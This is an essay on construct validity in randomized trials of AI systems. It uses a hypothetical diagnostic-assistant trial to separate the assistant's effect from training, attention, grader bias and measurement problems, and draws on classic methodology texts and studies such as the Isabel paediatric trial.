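# Construct validity in evaluations of AI systems: separating the system's effect from training, attention and other factors

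## Why random assignment does not settle what caused a result

Construct validity is the extent to which what a study did and measured matches the concepts used in its conclusions. In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), the issue arises mostly in trials that compare people who have an AI system with people who do not. The system might be a diagnostic assistant for doctors, a coding tool for programmers or an automated tutor for pupils. Such trials borrow their methods from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers have argued about construct validity since the 1950s. The people who get the system usually also get something else, such as training or attention, which may have produced the result.

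In a hypothetical trial, a health authority randomly chooses some of its clinics to receive a diagnostic assistant, a program that suggests diagnoses based on a patient's history and test results. Staff at these clinics also receive two hours of training and meet weekly to review difficult cases. The other clinics carry on as before. A year later, the clinics with the assistant diagnose more accurately than the others, by a margin too large to attribute to chance, and the authority announces that its AI assistant improves diagnosis.

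The lottery shows that the assistant, the training and the meetings together improved diagnosis, but not which of them was responsible. The assistant may have caused the whole improvement. A weekly hour on hard cases might have achieved as much by itself, or the assistant may have been useless until staff had the training. Any of these would have produced the result the authority got. Repeating the trial with ten times as many clinics would only measure the combined effect more precisely.

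### What the lottery does

The authority's announcement contains two *constructs*, the concepts an evaluation makes a claim about. "AI assistance" is the claimed cause and diagnostic skill is the claimed effect. Nobody can observe diagnostic skill directly, so the trial needs an *operational measure*, a concrete procedure that stands for the construct, such as measuring the share of test cases that a clinic diagnoses correctly. The *treatment* is whatever one group receives and the other does not. Here it is a *bundle* of the system and everything else that only the treated clinics get. The *comparison condition* is what the other clinics get, in this case nothing new. A *confound* is another variable that could account for the result. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) gives the example of the link between education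 and income, which may exist because intelligence or family background raises both.

*Random assignment* is any procedure that places people or clinics in groups by chance alone, with each having some chance of landing in each group. It deals with a great many confounds at once. In a trial of psychotherapy for stress, participants will fall ill, divorce and change jobs whatever the researchers do. As Shadish and colleagues explain, randomization prevents none of these events, but it makes them equally likely in both groups. One group may still have worse luck than the other, just as a well-shuffled deck deals some players better hands, and statistical tests allow for that. The usual model of such a trial is

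Yᵢ = μ + βZᵢ + eᵢ

where Yᵢ is person i's stress score, μ is a constant, Zᵢ is 1 for someone in therapy and 0 for someone who is not, and eᵢ collects every other cause of stress. Because chance alone sets Z, it has no systematic connection with e, and the estimate of β is free of bias. None of this bears on what Z stands for. Z goes from 0 to 1 for the whole of what a treated person gets, and β is the effect of that whole.

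Psychotherapy includes the therapist's words, but also a sympathetic manner, framed degrees on the wall, an office that looks like a doctor's, and some arrangement about payment. Shadish and colleagues call this a "molar package" (molar meaning taken as a whole) and hold that an experiment tests the package, not just the part the researcher had in mind. One of their examples is an early evaluation of the children's programme *Sesame Street*. The evaluators varied how much encouragement children got to watch it, and critics replied that the study had not separated the effect of watching from the effect of being encouraged. The critics did not object to random assignment itself, which determines who gets each condition but not what the condition includes.

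The same point follows from what an effect is. Shadish and colleagues define it as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause. Nobody can observe what would have happened. Their example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that damages the brain unless the infant starts a special diet in the first weeks of life. One can name the gene, the missing enzyme or the diet as the cause of a child's outcome, and each choice requires a different comparison. To name the assistant as the cause, the health authority needs to know how clinics do with the training and the case review but without the assistant, and its trial included no such clinics.

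### Two sides of construct validity

Construct validity therefore concerns both the cause and the effect in a causal claim. For the effect, the question is whether the outcome measure measures what it is meant to measure. Some immigrants to the United States were labeled "retarded" after scoring low on intelligence tests, but their scores may have reflected unfamiliarity with the language and American culture.

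For the cause, the question is whether the treatment's name describes it accurately. Shadish and colleagues describe research on drunk drivers that compared jail with milder penalties such as fines. After many studies found that jail did no more to prevent reoffending, researchers began to ask whether drivers experience jail as the more severe penalty. They were questioning whether the finding was about severity, without disputing the finding itself.

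Researchers have not given equal care to the cause and the outcome. Laboratory psychologists focus on the cause because they want to test a theory. In Leon Festinger's experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, researchers wrote detailed scripts, rehearsed them, and then checked whether participants had perceived the situation as intended. Shadish and colleagues observe that applied researchers tend to put more care into the outcome, because a study that measures the wrong outcome looks irrelevant to everyone who might use it. Nearly all trials of AI systems are applied research, so we should expect them to treat the cause less carefully, and the health authority's announcement is a typical example.

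The imbalance also has historical causes. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955 for psychological tests. Their question was about what a test score reflects, not about experiments. Donald Campbell was meanwhile developing a separate scheme for experiments, partly because, he later said, the statistics of the 1950s had left students believing that randomization dealt with every threat to validity. Thomas Cook and Campbell combined the two approaches in 1979. They took construct validity from testing and extended it from outcomes to treatments. Shadish and colleagues note that Cronbach credited Cook and Campbell with this extension. The 2002 book extended it again, to the people and settings in a study.

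Leonard Adelman's 1991 tutorial on evaluation extended these methods to decision support systems and expert systems, the advice-giving programs of the time. An evaluator of such a program faced much the same problem as the health authority. Trials of how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task are now called *human uplift studies*. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies (RCT is short for randomized controlled trial). The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized, with samples from under 20 people to nearly 5,000 and a median of 110. Seven aimed in some way to find out how far a language model could help an attacker. Governments and AI companies use such results when deciding whether to release a model, so it matters a good deal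 whether the model or something else produced them.

### Four types of validity and the threats to one of them

Cook and Campbell's 1979 scheme, which the 2002 book keeps with some changes, has four parts. *Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the treatment and the outcome vary together. *Internal validity* concerns whether they do so because the treatment, as people received it, affected the outcome, as researchers measured it. *Construct validity* concerns whether the general terms in the conclusion fit the particular people, settings, treatment and measures in the study. *External validity* concerns whether the causal relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures.

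The clinic trial does well on statistical conclusion validity and internal validity, but is weak on construct validity. Anyone who wants to extend the result to hospitals must also establish external validity. Validity is a property of a conclusion rather than a method, so a randomized trial can justify a claim about the effect of the whole bundle without justifying the same claim about the assistant alone.

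Confounds can threaten either internal or construct validity, and Shadish and colleagues offer a test for telling the two kinds apart. A confound threatens internal validity if it could have occurred and produced the outcome without the treatment. An example is an able new doctor who happens to join a treated clinic. A confound threatens construct validity if it arises because somebody introduced the treatment. Examples are the weekly case review and the disappointment of clinics that lost the draw.

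The 2002 book lists fourteen threats to construct validity, eleven of which bear directly on whether an AI system caused a result. The other three (mono-method bias, treatment-sensitive factorial structure and reactive self-report changes) matter here mostly for how a study records its outcomes.

| Threat | What it could look like in the clinic trial |
|---|---|
| Inadequate explication of constructs | The authority never says whether "AI assistance" includes learning to use the assistant |
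| Construct confounding | The case review improves diagnosis and the assistant gets the credit |
| Mono-operation bias | One product stands for diagnostic assistants in general |
| Confounding constructs with levels of constructs | Staff hardly open the assistant, and the report concludes that AI does not help |
| Reactivity to the experimental situation | Staff guess what the study is testing and try to supply it |
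| Experimenter expectancies | Trainers let staff see that they expect better diagnoses |
| Novelty and disruption effects | A new tool excites staff for a while, or upsets a routine that worked |
| Compensatory equalization | Managers find extra help for the clinics that lost the draw |
| Compensatory rivalry | Comparison clinics set out to show that they can match the machine |
| Resentful demoralization | Comparison clinics lose heart |
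| Treatment diffusion | Comparison staff consult a chatbot on their own phones |

Several of these threats affect the comparison group. Equalization, rivalry and diffusion narrow the gap between the groups, which can make a useful system look useless, while demoralization widens it. All of them have occurred in real trials. In a Florida experiment on job training, about a quarter of the control group crossed over and got the training. In a study of day treatment for homeless people with substance abuse problems, service providers complained that the comparison was unfair and gave some of the extra services to clients who were supposed to receive ordinary care. Shadish and colleagues give an example of rivalry that resembles AI evaluations in which workers fear being replaced. Commercial contractors, paid by how much pupils learned, threatened to replace the teachers in the control classes,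 and those teachers may have performed much better than usual as a result. This is called the John Henry effect, after the legendary steel driver who outworked a steam drill.

### A dispute about where things belong

Writers on AI trials use the same four types of validity but disagree about which threats belong to each. The clearest example is *expectancy effects*, which are changes caused by what participants or researchers believe the system will do. Shadish and colleagues place these effects, along with novelty, under construct validity because the beliefs are part of the treatment people actually received. Paskov and colleagues classify them as threats to internal and external validity, and do the same for AI literacy, meaning participants' skill in using AI systems. They classify AI use by the control group as a threat to internal validity alone. Cook and Campbell also placed treatment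 diffusion there in 1979, before the 2002 book moved it.

Paskov and colleagues define construct validity broadly enough to cover interventions as well as measures, and they place badly chosen control conditions under it. It is therefore a little surprising that they treat expectancy as a problem for internal and external validity. They argue that it damages internal validity when a reader takes the result to isolate what the model can do, and external validity when a reader compares studies that framed the system differently. The point about external validity seems right. But under the 2002 scheme, the first problem would be one of construct validity, because giving people the system had an effect and the doubt is whether "model capability" is the right name for the cause.

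AI literacy is harder to classify because the term covers two situations. Random assignment balances the skill participants already have, apart from chance differences, so the remaining question is mainly which users the result applies to. But if the trial trains only the treated group, that training is part of what the group receives along with the AI system, and the problem is better classified as one of construct validity.

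*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026), a set of 33 guidelines, adopts the 2002 framework by name but divides the types of validity differently. It defines construct validity only as whether the outcome measures capture the ability of interest, such as coding competence or diagnostic reasoning. It places the question of what caused the result under internal validity, which it treats as whether a difference is due to access to a specific AI system rather than to confounders. In the 2002 book, internal validity covers only whether the package as a whole caused the difference, not which part of it did. The guidelines also depart from their own narrow definition of construct validity. One advises against giving the AI group a better interface as well as the AI, and lists unequal interfaces as a threat to both construct and internal validity. Another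 does the same for unequal effort.

The boundary between internal and construct validity was disputed long before trials of language models. Cronbach argued in 1982 that internal validity, taken without concepts, was "trivial, past-tense, and local", since nobody wants to know only that something made a difference on one occasion. Other critics wanted to make it part of construct validity. Shadish and colleagues accept that researchers always think in concepts, but reply that finding a cause and naming it are separate tasks, so researchers can find a cause and still misname it. They cite the Hawthorne factory studies, where researchers first credited changes in the lighting and later the presence of observers. Their reply seems sound, and the clinics support it, since the authority found a cause but misnamed it.

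The label has some practical consequences because it suggests a remedy. A reviewer who sees "internal validity" will check the randomization, the dropouts and the monitoring of the control group, all of which can be in order even when the case review produces the effect credited to the assistant. "Construct validity" directs the reviewer to the contents of the treatment and of the comparison condition. A reader who associates randomization with internal validity may also wrongly assume that a randomized trial has dealt with expectancy. A definition of construct validity that mentions only outcomes does not prevent this mistake. Tagging a problem under both kinds of validity, as the guidelines do with interfaces, guards against it fairly well, though it is less tidy.

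Whether a problem concerns internal validity or construct validity also affects how much of the finding still holds. If the weakest treated clinics dropped out before the final test, and their absence explains the whole gain, there is no effect to explain. If the case review meeting explains the gain, the effect is real, and another authority that bought the same bundle of software and meetings for similar clinics could reasonably hope for a similar result. However, the advice on whether to pay for the software or the meetings would change.

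The label changes neither the size of the distortion nor the way to remove it. Giving the comparison clinics the same training and case review removes those two confounds. Shadish and colleagues describe themselves as "modestly dismayed" at how many meanings the labels have acquired, admit to having caused some of the confusion, and ask that people use the labels only with a description of what they mean. The reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides much of that description without the labels, in a sentence that names the population, the condition people were in, the size of the change, the outcome, the comparison and the period. Using this template, the health authority would report that a diagnostic assistant, two hours of training and a weekly case review raised accuracy on a set of test cases over one year, compared with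 clinics that received nothing.

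## Turning a concept into measures

The health authority measured accuracy on a set of test cases, but its announcement was about diagnosis. To draw a conclusion about diagnostic skill from accuracy on those cases, an evaluator has to define the skill, choose cases that represent it, decide how to score the answers, and check that the scores behave as a measure of that skill should. A mistake at any of these steps weakens the conclusion, even if the assistant is the only difference between the two groups of clinics.

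### Defining diagnostic skill

"Diagnostic skill with an AI assistant" has at least two meanings. It can mean how well clinicians diagnose while the assistant is open in front of them, or how well they diagnose on their own after months of using it. A hospital that will always have the software may care only about the first, while a medical school should worry about the second. Which of them a trial measures depends on whether participants may use the assistant during the final test. (Trials of AI tutors face the same choice when pupils sit a test with ChatGPT still available.)

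Suppose the authority chooses the first meaning. It defines diagnostic skill as the ability to use the information available at a first consultation to draw up a list of possible diagnoses that includes every one that matters for the patient's safety and few that do not. The definition leaves out taking a history, choosing a treatment, explaining the diagnosis to the patient and working fast. These also matter, but they are separate constructs and need their own measures.

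Readers can only judge the evidence for a measure if they know what the concept includes and excludes. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine two people who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. The first means only open attacks on others, while the second also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not.

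Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things. They call this system of laws a *nomological network*. In their hypothetical example, a test may measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with ratings of the students' tenseness by their fraternity brothers. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.) The scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims. These low correlations are as informative as the high ones because they make it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

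The authority could write down a similar network before it collects any data:

| Compared with the diagnostic score | Expected relation | What a surprise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses confirmed at follow-up | Strong | The score reflects something other than being right |
| Seniority | Consultants above students, with overlap | The cases are too easy or too hard, or test something else |
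| Quality of the treatment plan | Moderate | If very strong, the two scores measure one thing |
| Length and polish of the written answer | Close to zero | Graders are rewarding prose |

The overlap in the second row is deliberate. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a test can match a group difference too closely. In their example, an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect. A score that placed every consultant above every student would probably measure years in the job. They also warn that a prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, because the network is wrong, or because the study was a poor test of the prediction.

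### Choosing and scoring the cases

Nobody can test clinicians on every possible patient, so the test cases are a sample. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a measure covers only part of the construct. Using only textbook cases, for example, would underrepresent diagnostic skill and make an assistant that handles such cases well look better than it is. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when scores also vary for reasons outside the construct. Very long case descriptions would add this variance, because fast readers would score higher.

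Evaluators often use whatever questions are readily available. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score does not predict how it would do with larger numbers.

Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, took more care. They studied Isabel, a web-based system that suggests ten diagnoses after a clinician types in a child's symptoms and test results. One investigator wrote 72 short cases from the histories of real children in emergency departments. He and a paediatric consultant independently sorted them into 12 specialties and three levels of difficulty, and agreed on both for 42 cases. For a balanced set, the researchers drew 24 of these, two from each specialty at different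 levels of difficulty. Dropping the disputed cases may have removed some of the awkward ones that doctors meet in practice. Since every case was a finished summary, the study could not measure how well clinicians question a parent or examine a child. That omission would be acceptable under the authority's definition but not under a broader one.

If a score counted only the important diagnoses on a clinician's list, anybody could raise it by listing thirty diseases, and a system that prompts people to add diseases would look good for that reason alone. In the Isabel study, two experienced paediatricians judged how plausible each suggested diagnosis was, how likely it was in that setting and how much it would affect the patient's care. A clinician's list earned the top score of 1 only if it contained all the important diagnoses and nothing else.

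The researchers validated this score before relying on it. Raters scored the plans that 71 clinicians had drawn up for six of the cases, before and after seeing Isabel's advice. Agreement between raters was 0.79 for diagnoses and 0.72 for management plans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores separated consultants from medical students and correlated 0.65 with clinicians' overall opinions of the plans. The diagnostic and management scores correlated 0.51 with each other, so they were related but not interchangeable. This is much more validation than most evaluators do, but six cases are few, and an opinion about a plan is not very independent of a panel's rating of the same plan. A comparison with patients' later outcomes would have been stronger evidence.

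In the main study, 76 participants made 751 attempts at cases, and the mean diagnostic score rose by 0.044 after they consulted Isabel. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports a later use of such scores on 104 real cases. The diagnostic score rose by 6.9 points on average and the score for clinical action plans by only 1.5, a difference that a single score for "clinical quality" would not have shown.

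### Reliability and the size of an effect

*Reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it. In the classical theory of tests, an observed score X is a true score T plus random error, and the reliability ρ is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

Random error does not shift the average of a large group, so the difference between two groups' averages stays about right. However, it spreads individual scores out. This matters because evaluators often report a standardised effect, d, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Error makes the observed standard deviation larger than the true one by a factor of 1/√ρ, and therefore

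observed d = true d × √ρ

If an assistant's true standardised effect (d) is 0.50 and the reliability of the score is 0.64, the trial will on average report 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with 1/d², so the trial needs about 56% more participants. Two equally useful assistants can also appear to differ because one trial was graded more reliably. Gilbert (2025), in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, found the same shrinkage in simulations and an empirical example. Standardised effects were smaller when analysts compared groups on summed test scores than when they used a statistical model that allows for measurement error.

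The usual remedy is to measure more than once. By a standard formula, averaging the scores of two equally good graders raises reliability from 0.64 to 0.78, which raises the reported effect in the example from 0.40 to 0.44. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, recommend that experimenters measure the main outcome in several ways and combine the results in a weighted index. Repeated measurement helps only if the errors are independent. If both graders overrate long answers, averaging their scores won't remove that error.

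### Convergence and discrimination

To catch a shared mistake, a researcher has to measure the same construct by a different method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones. It treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method, since some of the variation in scores comes from the test's format. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

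Suppose the authority measures both diagnostic skill and clarity of writing, each by two methods. In the first method, senior doctors read each clinician's case reports and rate them for diagnosis and clarity. The second method counts how many diagnoses match those confirmed at follow-up, and how many factual questions a nurse can answer after reading the report. The following correlations are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

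| Measure that passes | Diagnosis, rated | Clarity, rated | Diagnosis, counted | Clarity, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, rated | (0.80) | | | |
| Clarity, rated | 0.35 | (0.78) | | |
| Diagnosis, counted | **0.60** | 0.18 | (0.82) | |
| Clarity, counted | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.25 | (0.76) |

Campbell and Fiske look first for *convergence*: the bold figures should be well above zero. The remaining tests concern *discrimination*. Each bold figure should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, here 0.18 and 0.20. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured in the same way, here 0.35 and 0.25. This table passes on every count. (A further test, that the traits show the same pattern of relationships under every method, needs at least three traits.)

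| Measure that fails | Diagnosis, rated | Clarity, rated | Diagnosis, counted | Clarity, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, rated | (0.80) | | | |
| Clarity, rated | 0.72 | (0.78) | | |
| Diagnosis, counted | **0.25** | 0.24 | (0.82) | |
| Clarity, counted | 0.21 | **0.22** | 0.40 | (0.76) |

In the second table, the senior doctors' two ratings correlate 0.72 with each other, but their rating of diagnosis correlates only 0.25 with the count of correct diagnoses. They seem to form one general impression of a report and record it twice. An assistant that only improved the writing could then raise the "diagnosis" rating. The reliabilities are identical in the two tables, so an evaluator who checked only reliability would miss the problem.

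Campbell and Fiske reprint a correlation matrix from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the other matrices Campbell and Fiske found in the literature also showed strong effects of the measurement method.

Language models' benchmark scores also depend on how the answers are scored. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and examined which benchmarks ranked the models alike. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to answer, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). When they divided formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient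 for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. An evaluator who uses a language model to grade clinicians' answers should therefore treat that grading as a separate method and compare the marks with another kind of measure.

Desai and colleagues also found individual benchmarks whose names do not match what they measure. One is the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The analysis does not control for general ability, which may raise the correlations among all capability tests. It is therefore stronger evidence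 that BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias than that reasoning and knowledge are one construct.

### When a score means different things in the two groups

A measure can pass all these tests among clinicians who work alone and still mislead in a trial. The comparison between groups requires *measurement invariance*, which means that a given score has the same meaning in both. In a simple model,

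score = τ + λ × skill + error

where τ is the starting level and λ is the number of points that each unit of skill earns. Invariance requires τ and λ to be the same with and without the assistant. Suppose graders give polished reports four extra points out of 100 regardless of content, and the assistant polishes every report it touches. Then τ is four points higher in the treated group. If those clinicians score six points more than the others, only two points come from better diagnosis. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) describes the problem in terms of error, whose average and spread may differ between treatment groups. Unlike the random error that shrinks d, a difference in average error goes straight into the estimated effect and can inflate it, reverse it or create it from nothing.

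AI systems make this more likely because they can change an answer's appearance as well as its content. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists superficial fluency and verbosity among the ways AI can raise scores without improving the skill in question, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The authority could estimate it for its own graders by having a language model rewrite reports from clinicians who worked alone, without changing any diagnosis, and sending the original and rewritten versions to different graders. Any difference in the diagnosis ratings would then be due to the way the reports were written.

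Trials of psychotherapy offer direct evidence that a treatment can change what a measure means. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* examined questionnaires from three randomized trials. In one of them, the item "Physically, I feel exhausted" became less important to the measurement of fatigue among patients who had therapy, with no significant change in the control group. Their answers to that item improved less than their fatigue did, so in this case the shift made the item understate the improvement. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* found signs of such shifts in the treated groups of every trial it reanalysed, and in some control groups. According to *Response shifts in mental health interventions* (2013), they were more apparent with psychotherapy than with medication, which makes total scores a doubtful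 basis for comparing the two. Similarly, doctors who have worked with an AI assistant for a year may understand "confident in my diagnosis" differently than they did before, and their answers to a questionnaire about confidence would then no longer measure the same thing.

Speed should be measured separately from accuracy. Suppose a clinician working alone handles ten cases an hour and gets 80% right, but with an assistant handles fourteen and gets 70% right. Correct diagnoses rise from 8 to 9.8 an hour, but wrong ones rise from 2 to 4.2, and by the authority's definition diagnostic skill has fallen. A trial that reports only time saved or correct answers per hour cannot show this decline.

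### Blinded grading and agreement between raters

Graders who know which reports came from the assisted group may let their opinion of AI affect their marks. *Blinded grading* hides this information from them. In the Isabel study, the panel graded a single pooled list for each case, which contained all participants' decisions from before and after they saw the advice. One investigator had first matched each diagnosis to its nearest equivalent in Isabel's database. This removed differences in wording, and with them most of the risk that fluent prose would sway the panel. But the matching itself required some judgement, so the person doing it should also be blinded.

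Graders who read free text may recognise an AI system's style, so removing the group's name is not enough to blind them. To check the blinding, an evaluator can ask graders to guess which group each report came from. If they do better than chance, the blinding has at least partly failed. It is safer to have someone extract the diagnoses into a standard form before grading, provided the construct doesn't include the report's style.

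At least two people should grade the same sample of reports independently. The percentage on which they agree can mislead, because two graders who both pass most answers will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark 80% of answers as correct, they will agree on 68% of answers by chance alone. Observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, which is conventionally considered only moderate. For numerical ratings, researchers use an intraclass correlation, the statistic behind the 0.79 in the Isabel study. Either figure can be high when graders share a bias, so agreement cannot replace blinding. The evaluator should also calculate agreement within each group, because graders may find the assisted reports harder to tell apart.

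### How often evaluators check their measures

Few evaluators of decision support systems report having done any of this. *A review of measurement practice in studies of clinical decision support systems* (2019) covered 391 studies of systems for doctors, published between 1998 and 2017. The reviewers searched each paper for evidence that the researchers had considered the validity or reliability of their measures or had reused an existing measure, and found none in 280 studies (72%). Evidence on reliability appeared in 45 studies (12%) and evidence on validity in 33 (8%). Five of those 33 assessed validity themselves, and the rest relied on earlier work. Of the 68 measures with some evidence of validity, two scored the quality of doctors' diagnostic decisions, and one of them was the Isabel score.

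The 72% probably overstates the neglect. Researchers may have checked a measure without reporting it, and a trial that uses a routine laboratory test has less need to check it. The reviewers also agreed poorly at first, with a kappa of 0.34 when two of them independently assessed 50 studies. They discussed the differences until they agreed, but then had only one reviewer code each remaining study and did not measure agreement again. Still, the studies without evidence mostly used behavioural measures, such as the number of prescriptions that complied with a guideline. Even these counts depend on somebody's judgement of what complies, and two people may judge differently. *Real-World Performance Measurement of Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) still describes gaps in measurement as an obstacle to assessing such tools.

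The record for language model benchmarks is better in some respects. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences by keyword, screened the results, and had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53%, but fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two experts coded 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a version of kappa, so the percentages are approximate. The 53% is not comparable with the 8% for clinical studies, because Bean and colleagues counted any argument for validity, including an author's remark that the tasks were realistic.

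Psychologists, who invented these methods, do not always follow them either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have quantified construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised, and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Whether validation is too slow for AI

Evaluators of AI systems object that a careful validation could take longer than the life of the product, because developers replace their models every few months. The Isabel study supports this objection. Its participants worked through the cases between February and August 2002, and the results appeared in April 2006, a delay that would leave a language model long obsolete.

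Researchers need to validate the measure of diagnostic skill, and that skill does not change when a company releases a new model. The 2019 review similarly argues that not every evaluation needs its own measurement study if researchers reuse good instruments. Researchers can also validate a measure with a trial's own data. Ramnarayan and colleagues tested their score on 190 of the case attempts from the main study, so they did not need to recruit anyone new. A measure's faults also do not necessarily disappear with the next generation of models. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and found much the same patterns.

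This reply seems right about most of the steps, but not about invariance. A score that was fair to one assistant may be unfair to its successor if the successor writes longer or more confident answers. Test cases can also become too easy as assistants improve, so that all the assistants score near the top and the scores no longer show real differences. Desai and colleagues had to set aside four benchmarks because they hardly separated the best models from the middling ones. An evaluator who reuses a validated score should first try the cases on the new assistant and repeat the experiment with rewritten reports, which needs only a small sample and a few hours of the graders' time.

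## What each group in a trial actually receives

With a sound measure of diagnostic skill, the health authority can see how far apart its two groups of clinics ended up. To explain the gap, it also needs to know exactly what each group received. Let Y(s, b) be the average percentage of test cases that clinics diagnose correctly, where s is 1 for clinics with the assistant and 0 for clinics without it. The value of b is 1 for clinics with the rest of the bundle, meaning the training and the weekly case review, and 0 for clinics without it. The trial measured only two of the four possible averages, Y(1,1) in the treated clinics and Y(0,0) in the others.

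### Splitting the measured difference

The difference between those two averages is always the sum of three parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = system alone + rest alone + interaction

system alone = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

rest alone = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

The *interaction* is whatever the system and the rest achieve together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the true rates of correct diagnosis are these invented ones:

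| | No training or review | Training and review |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 67% |
| Assistant | 64% | 72% |

The trial reports a gain of 12 points. The assistant alone adds 4, and the training and review alone add 7. The remaining point comes from the interaction between them, perhaps because trained staff describe their cases to the assistant more fully. In clinics that already have the training and review, the assistant raises accuracy by 5 points, from 67% to 72%. A reader who credits the assistant with all 12 points overstates its effect by a factor of two to three.

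Whether 4 or 5 is the right figure depends on the decision. An authority that plans to send every clinic a login and nothing else should expect 4 points. One whose clinics already train their staff and review cases should expect 5. If the clinics already have the assistant and the authority is deciding whether to add the training and meetings, the relevant figure is 8 points (72 − 64).

Nobody can recover these figures from the trial's own results, because very different facts would have produced the same 12 points:

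| What is going on | System only | Rest only | System alone | Rest alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 64% | 67% | +4 | +7 | +1 |
| The assistant does nothing | 60% | 72% | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| Neither part works without the other | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| Both parts catch the same mistakes | 69% | 70% | +9 | +10 | −7 |
| Untrained staff follow the assistant's bad advice | 56% | 67% | −4 | +7 | +9 |

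An authority that bought the software without the training would gain 9 points in the fourth case and lose 4 in the fifth. An experiment with all four groups would distinguish between the cases.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Nobody can use an assistant without some kind of screen, and most people need a few minutes to learn what to type. Since these things can't be separated from the system, it makes sense to count them as part of it and to say so. If a vendor won't sell the software without its training course, the course is arguably part of the system too, at least for a buyer.

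### Versions of one treatment

The usual definition of an effect compares Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, to Y(0), the outcome without it, and uses a single symbol for the treatment. To connect these to data, researchers assume *consistency*, which means that the outcome they observe in someone who got treatment a is that person's Y(a), however the treatment was delivered. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that in a hospital, the equipment, clinician and workflow must therefore make no difference to the patient's outcome. Many treatments don't meet this requirement. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop early and mothers who continue for at least three months, at the breast or with a bottle. "Having an AI assistant" is at least as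 imprecise.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) deals with this by writing Y(a, k) for the outcome under version k of treatment a. If any of three surgeons might perform an operation, a patient has three possible outcomes with surgery, one for each surgeon. When all versions lead to the same outcome, researchers can ignore k. When they do not, a randomized trial still estimates how the average outcome would differ if everyone were assigned to the treatment rather than the control condition, with each person getting whichever version of that condition they would have got anyway. Researchers do not need to record who got which version to estimate this.

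VanderWeele and Hernán use the word "policy" for a treatment together with the rule, possibly unknown, that determines its version. In these terms, the authority's 12 points are the effect of a policy of supplying the assistant as this authority did. They warn that even after such a trial, the claim that treatment is better than control remains ambiguous, because some versions of the control might beat some versions of the treatment. That is the case here, since clinics with only the training and review reach 67%, while clinics with only the assistant reach 64%.

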